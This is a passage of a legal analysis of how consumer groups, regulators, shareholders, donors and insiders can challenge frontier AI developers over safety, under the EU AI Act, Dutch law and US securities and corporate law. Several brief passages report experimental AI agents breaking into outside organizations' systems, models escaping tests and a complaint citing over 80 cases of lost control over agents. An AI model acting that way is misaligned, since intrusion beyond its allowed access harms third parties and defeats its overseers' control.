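The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, added itself to the directive's annex. The amendment, on the European Commission's *Article 110* page, covers the whole act and appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, when most of the act took effect.

The AI Act requires more of developers than the American state laws do. The act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a safeguard was too weak, not only that the company had broken its own promise.

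A developer would have two objections to a consumer organization's suit under Article 55. One is that the directive covers only breaches that harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests, and a model's potential to help build a biological weapon endangers everyone, not consumers in particular. The other is that Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of general-purpose model providers.

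The organization could answer that Article 88 divides work between regulators and doesn't mention courts. It could also point to the annex, which lists only certain articles of many other laws but has no such limit in its entry for the AI Act. A Dutch case gives the organization's position some support. It arose under the Digital Services Act, which also reserves enforcement of some duties of the largest platforms to the Commission. In October 2025, at the request of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to give users a lasting choice of a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, although Meta had argued that such disputes belonged with the Commission. No consumer organization appears to have tested the point against an AI developer under Article 55.

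A suit over advertising would be safer. If the developer in the invented case had told European customers that its model had the promised filter, a consumer organization could sue under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, which are also on the list. The court could order the developer to stop making the false claim, but the developer could comply by changing its advertising without changing the model.

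### Who can complain to a regulator

Article 85 of the AI Act also lets any person or organization with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't oblige it to open a case.

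The European Commission's AI Office handles complaints about some systems itself, including those that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. But the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A resident can use it to complain about ChatGPT as a product but not about OpenAI's assessment of the underlying model's risks.

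Article 89 gives that right to "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened to them on July 31, 2026. Such companies know the model better than most outsiders, but they depend on it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) points out that a company must complain under its own name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the developer can read the file when defending itself.

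| Who | What they can do | Can they raise a frontier model's risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organization | Complain under Article 85 | Not through the Commission's tool |
| A company building on the model | Complain under Article 89 | Yes |
| The act's panel of independent scientists | Send the AI Office an alert | Yes, if they suspect a concrete risk at EU level |
| A national authority | Ask the Commission to act | Yes, if its own work requires it |
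| Someone who works with the developer | Report anonymously to the AI Office | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has suggested a way around the obstacle in the first row. Article 85 doesn't require the breach to concern a finished system, so a resident could perhaps complain about a model to her national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. Nobody has confirmed that reading, and the Commission would still make the decision.

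Three kinds of challenger therefore have no clear route to court: frightened residents, groups that campaign on AI risk, and businesses attacked by a model they don't build on. Suing the Commission for failing to act would probably not work. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963) that a private party can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), the court used that rule to reject a case by families who said the EU's climate targets were too weak. Their problem was much the same as Hunt's, since they shared the danger with too many other people.

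### How the AI Office has used its powers

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 8, 2026, postponed the separate rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

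The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled, which no American official can do under the state frontier laws. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. But it also describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

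According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported more than 30 recipients.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The inquiry concerns the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests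 covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

In September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond requests for information so far.

### Does the act cover internal testing?

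The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and under Article 2(8) the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Huxiu's commentary adds that the act's definitions support the same conclusion, since a "provider" is a company that puts a model on the EU market or a system into service there. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't regulate how OpenAI tests a model before release, although it can recall one that the company already sells.

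One weak reply is that Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached the real world. The act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so it fits an accidental escape badly. A better reply is that some duties clearly start before release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and it can hardly assess a model's risks in time for release without testing it first. The Commission can also ask how a company tests models when it checks the ones already on sale.

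The same issue arises when a company uses a model only for its own work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the act that would cover such use, and the objections to them. The act treats supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service, which supports the case for coverage if a developer's European staff use the system, but not if all the work happens in California.

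No EU court appears to have ruled on these questions. The problem does not arise in California's case against OpenAI because the state's nuisance and consumer protection laws make no exception for research.

### Dutch collective actions

Some European countries go further than the directive. Since 1994, Dutch law has let a foundation or association sue to protect other people's interests if its founding documents commit it to those interests. The organization doesn't have to be on an official list, and the people it represents don't have to be consumers. A reform in 2020 allowed such organizations to claim damages and tightened the rules on how they govern themselves and whom they represent. Judges can relax some of these rules for public-interest cases that don't seek damages.

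The best-known example is a suit by the environmental group Milieudefensie, which sought to change the oil company Shell's conduct over the following decade. It began the case in 2018 with six other organizations and more than 17,000 Dutch citizens. They argued that Shell's emissions breached the general duty of care in Dutch law, although no statute had translated that duty into a numerical emissions limit.

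In May 2021 the district court in The Hague let Milieudefensie sue Shell on behalf of present and future residents of the Netherlands. It turned away the 17,000 citizens who had joined the suit, because they had no interest separate from the one the associations represented. In an American federal court, the associations would have had standing only if at least one of those citizens did. The court then ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn.

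The appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but could not determine a precise percentage, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The judges also doubted that an order about customers' emissions would work, because other companies could sell the fuel Shell stopped selling. In Hawaii, OpenAI made almost the same argument about its rivals, and it helped to defeat standing. The argument came up in The Hague only after both sides had presented their evidence on climate science.

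Milieudefensie appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on May 22, 2026. The court will decide whether the appeals judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast an advisory opinion from the court's advocate general by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of that year. In April 2026 Milieudefensie also filed a second suit, over Shell's plans to produce more gas, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2026).

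A Dutch association that asked a judge to make an AI developer "safe enough" would face the same problem Milieudefensie had with its percentage, because scientists agree even less about acceptable AI risk than about emissions. It would do better to ask for something the developer had already promised, such as running a specific test before release, so that the judge would not have to invent a standard. Enforcing the order could be harder than getting it. Shell had its headquarters in The Hague when Milieudefensie sued, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and an American court might not enforce a Dutch order about how they test their models.

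## Shareholders and donors as plaintiffs, and the record of securities class actions

An investor who loses money because an AI company lied to her has suffered an ordinary financial injury. She doesn't have to be on an approved list, as a European consumer organization does, or persuade a judge that a possible disaster counts as harm. But securities law lets her sue only over what the company told the market, and company law sometimes lets her sue over how the directors ran the business. Neither lets her sue because a model endangers everyone else. A donor to a non-profit developer is usually in a weaker position, since she has given her money away.

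### Suing over a false safety claim

Most investor suits rely on Rule 10b-5, a federal rule against fraud in buying or selling securities. The plaintiff must have bought or sold shares, and must prove four main things:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors.
- It knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.
- She relied on the statement.
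- The falsehood caused her loss.

Suppose the developer in the invented case is publicly traded. In March it tells investors that its filter has passed outside testing, although nobody tested it. An investor then buys 1,000 shares at $100 each. In June the company discloses that someone has used the model in an attempted attack and admits that the filter never existed. The share price falls to $88.

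The investor can easily prove the statement false here because the company described a specific test. A vague promise to take safety seriously would probably not be enough, since judges treat such promises as ordinary promotion. To prove intent, the investor would need evidence, such as an email, that the chief executive had been told nobody ran the test.

An investor who sues over a company's public statement may never have read it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let judges presume that investors rely on a market price that reflects a company's public statements. Without that presumption, a class action would seldom be possible, because each investor would have to prove what she had read.

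The investor must also show how much of the loss came from the lie. If the whole market fell 4% over the same period, about $4 of the $12 drop came from the market rather than the company. The other $8 reflects both the false claim and the attack itself, and each side would hire economists to estimate how much each contributed. If the judge accepted a figure of $5 a share for the false claim, the investor's damages would be $5,000.

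Someone who bought shares in February and kept them could not sue under the rule, because the false statement came after the purchase. Nobody could sue under it if the company openly released the model without a filter, even if the attack then ruined the share price. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 covers deception, not mismanagement. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it held that complete silence doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. AI developers can no longer stay completely silent, because state law requires them to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Investors could sue over false claims in those documents as well as in financial reports.

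### Safety claims in mining and oil

Investors have recovered large sums over false safety claims in other industries. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had boasted about its safety record while hiding how dangerous its mines were. A judge let the case go ahead, and the company that had bought Massey settled it for $265 million.

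BP's investors made a similar claim after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded the same month. They said BP had exaggerated its safety improvements, and they wanted the whole fall in the share price as damages because a hidden risk had come about. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit appeals court would not let them sue as a class over this claim, reasoning that some of them would have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. It did allow a class action over BP's later statements about how much oil was leaking, which BP settled for $175 million.

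The BP ruling is a problem for AI investors, many of whom knowingly accept a lot of risk. Anthropic's filing for its share sale has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A company that has given this warning can argue in court that it misled nobody.

A warning that something might happen doesn't protect a company if it has already happened. Google's parent, Alphabet, learned in 2018 that a software bug had exposed users' private data, but kept referring investors to its old, general warnings about security. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue in *In re Alphabet* (2021), and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer would risk a similar suit if it told investors its models "might" escape from a test after dozens had done so.

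### Whether investors have sued AI developers over safety

No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer over a false statement about catastrophic risk or about how it tests its models. Most AI-related investor suits accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI can do or how much money it makes.

Tesla's investors alleged that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024, partly because many of the statements were about future plans, which federal law protects more than statements about the present. An AI developer's safety framework contains both kinds of statement, such as the plan "we will test every model" and the factual claim "we tested this model", which investors can check.

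Few frontier developers had public shareholders until recently, which partly explains the lack of suits. Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, but the presumption of reliance applies only where there is an active public market. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a false claim about one model's testing may hardly affect their share prices.

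### Suing directors for poor oversight

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. She must normally have owned shares when the wrong happened. She must also ask the board to bring the case, or show that asking would be pointless because the directors could not judge it fairly.

The claim most relevant to safety comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about how American companies are run. The decision requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They can be liable if they set up no system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness is not enough to make them liable, and most such claims fail.

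A few shareholder suits have succeeded where safety was central to the company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue because the board had no committee, schedule or procedure for overseeing food safety, although food was all the company sold. Boeing's shareholders made the same argument after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Delaware's Court of Chancery let their suit proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

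Model safety is arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. But these developers have safety teams and committees, so a shareholder would have to show that the directors had ignored clear warnings. California's complaint against OpenAI describes more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of its agents. A *Caremark* plaintiff would need to know what the board heard about those cases and what it did next.

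Delaware judges are also much more willing to hold directors responsible for lawbreaking than for taking a bad business risk. After Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, the company's shareholders sued its directors for poor oversight of cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, noting that the company had committees responsible for cybersecurity and that the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke a law.

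California's SB 53 may help shareholders who sue directors, because it makes ignoring a published framework illegal. Directors who knowingly let the company release a model without a filter its framework promised would be allowing it to break the law. If the framework had never promised a filter, the same release would look like a business risk. Either way, the suit would be about harm to the company, so there would be little to recover if a dangerous release cost the company nothing.

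### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

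Under section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, an outsider's interest in the public benefit does not create a duty that directors owe to that outsider. A resident endangered by a release therefore can't sue to enforce the public benefit, and neither can an advocacy group that owns no shares.

Section 367 lets shareholders sue over how directors balance competing interests, but only if they together own at least 2% of the company. If the shares trade on a national exchange, shareholders who together own at least $2 million worth can also sue, even if that is less than 2%.

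Winning would be difficult even for a large shareholder. A director's decision satisfies the balancing duty if it is informed, free of a conflict of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." If the board in the invented case had read the test results and decided that releasing the model early would raise money for safety research, a judge would probably accept that decision even if she thought it wrong. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked whether the filter existed.

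The law also makes damages unlikely. A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages unless they were disloyal or acted in bad faith. Under section 365, failing to balance interests as required doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. The shareholders would then mainly be asking the judge to order the board to reconsider.

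The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on its progress toward the public benefit, including the standards it uses to measure that progress and facts about the results. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. A shareholder could use the report as evidence, but the board chooses the standards. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think this gives Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its success.

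### What Anthropic's share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

At that valuation, a 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, a $2 million stake is enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could some employees. A hundred people with $20,000 each could also sue together. The listing therefore cut the threshold by a factor of about 15,000.

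An advocacy organization with enough money could buy a stake in order to sue, but the ordinary rules for derivative suits would still require it to buy before the decision it wanted to challenge. It would also risk $2 million on a company whose share price its lawsuit might lower.

The $2 million threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. A shareholder with a single share can still bring a *Caremark* claim or join a class action under Rule 10b-5.

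The sale also gave investors a claim that is easier to bring than one under Rule 10b-5. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration statement, the document Anthropic filed to sell them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or, generally, that they relied on the statement. But they must trace their shares to the offering and have lost money compared with the offering price. The price rose on the first day of trading (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), so people who paid $83 had no such loss at that point.

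Anthropic's shareholders have little power to replace the board, so suing may matter more to them than to shareholders at most companies. Ortutay describes a board of seven. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects three directors. The other shareholders elect three more, but the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who needs the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

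The trust would be a natural plaintiff if the board neglected safety, but it probably couldn't bring a balancing suit by itself. It holds a single share, which it can't sell and which pays nothing, and that is neither 2% of the company nor $2 million worth of stock. The trust can remove the directors it elects, which would be quicker than suing them.

### Texas law and SpaceX

SpaceX, which became an AI developer with public shareholders in June 2026, has made shareholder suits much harder. Its companies run the chatbot Grok. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued those companies, alleging that they had misled consumers about Grok's safeguards against sexual images of children (Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). SpaceX said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

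A shareholder who thought SpaceX had also misled investors about those safeguards would probably have to sue alone. The company's bylaws ban class actions in every forum and send disputes to a Texas business court, arbitration or other courts in the Houston area, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Few shareholders would pay for a securities expert on their own to recover $5,000.

SpaceX also requires a shareholder to own 3% of the company before bringing a derivative suit. A 2025 Texas law allows companies to set that threshold. The Texas Lawbook calculated that a shareholder would need billions of dollars in SpaceX stock to meet it.

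| Company | Suit against directors | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over the balancing duty | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group | Over the balancing duty | 2%, or about $17 billion at a value of $850 billion |
| SpaceX | Any derivative suit | 3% |

OpenAI's threshold is so high because its shares are not listed. When it restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, so either could have met the threshold alone. Neither is likely to sue over a release when it stands to profit from that release. Employees and smaller investors could sue together if their combined shares met the threshold.

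SpaceX's rules are untested, and lawyers expect challenges and perhaps an impractical number of separate arbitrations, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the class action ban is more likely to be upheld for claims like those under Rule 10b-5, where federal arbitration law supports it, than for claims about the documents used to sell the shares.

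Anthropic and OpenAI would have more trouble following SpaceX in requiring shareholders to arbitrate while they remain Delaware companies. The law professor Mohsen Manesh argues in *Rebuttal to "Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses"* that Delaware bars companies from forcing federal securities claims into arbitration, though the two lawyers he was replying to read the statute the other way. A company could also avoid Delaware's law by reincorporating in Texas, as SpaceX did in 2024.

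### Why donors usually can't enforce a charity's purpose

A donor gives up ownership of the money, so courts traditionally rely on the attorney general to make sure that a charity uses it properly. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had given money for nursing scholarships, and the university later closed its nursing school. Connecticut's supreme court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not kept a right to control the gift. The rule protects charities from donors who want to run them, but no one enforces the terms of a gift if the attorney general isn't interested.

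A donor can, however, write conditions into the gift and reserve the right to enforce them. California also lets a charity's directors and officers sue over misuse of its assets, as can anyone who has a contractual or property interest in them or is authorized by the attorney general. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a director who loses her seat after suing can continue the case. Otherwise a board could end a suit by removing the director who brought it. A director who has already left can't start a suit based on her former position.

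The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power over OpenAI's non-profit to review its 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI agreed that the operating company's directors would consider only the mission, not profits, when deciding safety and security questions. That is stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing duty. But OpenAI made the commitment to the attorneys general, so a donor who thought OpenAI had broken it would still depend mainly on them to enforce it.

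### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested how far a very large donor could get in court. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and contributed about $38 million between then and May 2017. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. He sought more than $130 billion and an order making it a non-profit again, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

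To avoid the rule against donor suits, Musk argued that he had given the money for a particular purpose and so had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. California's attorney general had declined to join his case. OpenAI replied that Musk lacked standing, partly because much of the money had reached it through a donor-advised fund, a charity that passes on gifts at a donor's suggestion. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would go unenforced if donors lost their rights by using such a fund.

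The three-week trial was largely about when Musk had learned of the change. He testified that he did not know OpenAI was operating for profit until 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. Other evidence showed that Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure in 2017, and that OpenAI had set up a subsidiary with capped profits in 2019. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, an advisory jury found that he had brought every claim too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims permanently.

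Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had misled Musk. He said he would appeal, and no appeals court appears to have ruled yet.

The ruling on standing is encouraging for donors, but another court doesn't have to follow it, and few donors could afford such a case. The deadline for suing may be the bigger obstacle. A non-profit can drift from its purpose over several years, and a donor who waits to see how serious the change is may lose the right to sue. Musk also asked for OpenAI to be returned to non-profit control, which might have changed its incentives but would not have required any particular safety test or safeguard.

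A developer can instead appoint someone inside the company to protect its mission. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on companies that gave such guardians power to override investors. Only three companies have done this. One is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board has sued the company's owner, Unilever, more than once over the brand's social mission. The board could sue because it had a contract with Unilever. A developer could likewise give its guardian an explicit right to sue over violations of its safety framework.

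### How securities class actions turn out

Investors file far more suits than environmental groups do. *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, counts 226 securities class actions filed in 2024 and 207 in 2025. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun estimate that citizens brought roughly 80 suits a year against polluters. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts 121 securities class actions in that half-year, 30% more than in the previous six months. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) reports that another consultancy, NERA, found 118 in the same period.

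Fifteen of the 121 suits were related to AI, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. They made up 13% of Cornerstone's main category of filings but nearly three-quarters of the alleged losses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). These losses are falls in market value when bad news came out, and nobody has proved them. A small percentage fall in a very large company produces an enormous figure.

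More than half of securities class actions end in dismissal, and hardly any reach a verdict. In 2024, the last full year for which NERA's count clearly separates the outcomes, 124 cases were dismissed and 93 settled. The median settlement in 2024 was about $14 million, and the average was about three times as large because of a few very big cases. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the number and the value of settlements rose in the first half of 2026.

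Investors recover only a small part of what they say they lost. In recent years the median settlement has been around 2% or less of NERA's measure of losses, which compares the investors' results with the wider market. Cornerstone's narrower estimate of damages gives a higher share, but usually still below 10%.

Even so, settlements could be much larger than the penalties in the frontier AI laws. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering. If a false safety claim came to light and those shares fell 5% relative to the market, the buyers would lose about $4 billion. A settlement at 2% of that loss would be about $80 million, or 80 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

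### The 1995 Reform Act

In the early 1990s, companies complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell and then collected a settlement because defending the case cost more. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which made several changes:

- The complaint must set out specific facts that create a strong inference of intent. The Supreme Court later held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.
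- The plaintiff generally can't demand documents until the judge has refused to dismiss the case.
- Judges should normally choose the investor with the largest loss to lead the case, which often means a pension fund.
- Companies have more protection for predictions that carry a meaningful warning.

The share of cases ending in dismissal roughly doubled over the next decade. That could mean the act stopped weak suits or made good ones harder to bring, and there is evidence for both. Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard (2007) studied computer and software companies and found that suits filed after the act were more closely tied to signs of real fraud, such as corrected accounts. Stephen Choi (2007) found that the act had also discouraged suits with merit when no hard evidence was public at the start.

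Choi's finding is the more worrying one for AI. If a company lies about its profits, it may eventually have to correct its published accounts, and investors can cite the correction in their complaint. But most of the evidence that a company lied about a safety test is in its own files, which investors can't demand until they have shown a strong inference of intent. To show that, they would need a government investigation, a published audit or a former employee willing to talk.

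### Do the suits deter lying?

The best evidence comes from a 1999 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit interpreted the Reform Act more strictly than other appeals courts did, suddenly making it harder to sue companies in the western states. Justin Hopkins (2018) compared those companies with companies elsewhere and found that false accounts became more common among the western companies after the ruling. This suggests that the threat of a suit had deterred some of them from publishing false accounts.

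Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) used the same ruling, among other legal changes, and found that companies published fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit fell and more when it rose. This is roughly the opposite of the worry that the threat of suits makes companies say less. Presumably, revealing bad news early leaves a company less exposed to suits later.

Both studies are about financial information, which companies report every quarter in a standard form. Safety claims differ because a developer can make them vaguer without upsetting investors. The developer in the invented case might install the filter for fear of a suit, but it could also stop mentioning filters. State law limits how far it can go in saying less by requiring a framework, though the company still decides how much to promise in it.

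### The objection that shareholders pay themselves

The company or its insurer pays nearly all of a settlement, so the cost falls on the current shareholders, who usually did nothing wrong. Many of them are also members of the class. An index fund that owns 2% of the company and bought 2% of the shares sold during the fraud would in effect pay 2% of the settlement and receive 2% of it, minus the lawyers' share. Over many cases, such a fund is sometimes a shareholder bearing the cost and sometimes a class member receiving the money. The law professor John Coffee argued in 2006 that these suits mostly transfer money from investors to themselves and should make the guilty executives pay instead.

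Executives and directors seldom pay with their own money. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched 25 years of litigation for cases in which outside directors, who don't work for the company, had paid anything themselves, and found 13.

Defenders of the suits reply that deterrence doesn't depend on compensating anyone. Managers dislike having their emails examined in a lawsuit and possibly losing their jobs, even if the insurer pays. The objection is also weaker after a share offering. Investors who buy from the company itself, as most of Anthropic's new shareholders did, give it money that it can return if it misled them, whereas in an ordinary trade the money goes to other investors.

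A securities settlement still pays nothing to people who did not trade the company's securities. If a model released without its filter had helped someone attack a hospital, the patients would not be part of the investors' case, and the company could settle that case without changing the model.

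## How often insiders start or support cases

Most people who want to challenge an AI developer's safety decision will need help from an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or officer who knows things the public doesn't. Plaintiffs in many pollution cases don't need one, because factories have to publish their discharge figures. At an AI company, only a small team may know whether a safety test took place, so its members are valuable witnesses but easy to identify.

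The main counts of environmental citizen suits don't show how often an employee helped, but insiders matter when the pollution is hidden. A ship can dump oily waste at sea with only the crew watching. A federal law lets judges pay informants up to half of the fine. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* reported a pipe that the crew used to bypass the ship's pollution controls. Princess Cruise Lines eventually paid $40 million, and a judge awarded the engineer about $1 million. A developer's internal testing is more like dumping at sea than a factory's discharge into a river, because it is hard for outsiders to see.

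### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from securities class actions and dropped those that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud. The table leaves out frauds that the company itself revealed.

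| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Others, including short sellers | about 20% |

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The federal government pays for much of American health care, so an employee there can often bring a qui tam suit and earn a reward. Dyck and colleagues checked whether something else about health care explained the difference. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to come forward. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for that. However, the comparison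 rests on only 27 employee cases across the whole sample.

The 17% figure probably understates what insiders contribute, because the researchers credited only whoever set events in motion. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the whistleblower. They also acknowledged that employees might have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others they credited.

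### Insiders in qui tam and securities cases

Insiders start most qui tam suits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, obtained court documents for 1,926 suits filed between 1994 and 2012 and found that about 70% of the relators were employees. An earlier study of 379 health care fraud cases put the share at 75%, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblowers’ impact on health care fraud examined by Annals of Internal Medicine*. Ordinary staff filed about 59% of the employee suits in the 2021 sample and senior executives only 4%. Ordinary staff far outnumber executives, but the gap still suggests that an engineer who ran a safety test is more likely to become a relator than the executive who approved the release.

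In securities cases, insiders usually appear as confidential witnesses. The investors' lawyers interview former employees and include their accounts in the complaint without naming them. Courts differ on how much weight to give these accounts. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York accepted them if the complaint described the witnesses' jobs well enough to show that they would have known the facts. In *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007), the appeals court in Chicago told judges to discount them, usually steeply, because nobody can check an unnamed person's motives or knowledge.

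*City of Livonia v. Boeing* (2013) is a warning for anyone planning a similar case about AI. Investors alleged that Boeing had concealed failed stress tests on its 787 airliner, relying on a confidential witness who supposedly had direct knowledge of the tests. The man later denied the story, and he turned out to have worked for a contractor, not Boeing. The appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal and told the trial judge to consider penalizing the investors' lawyers.

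### Do insiders make cases stronger?

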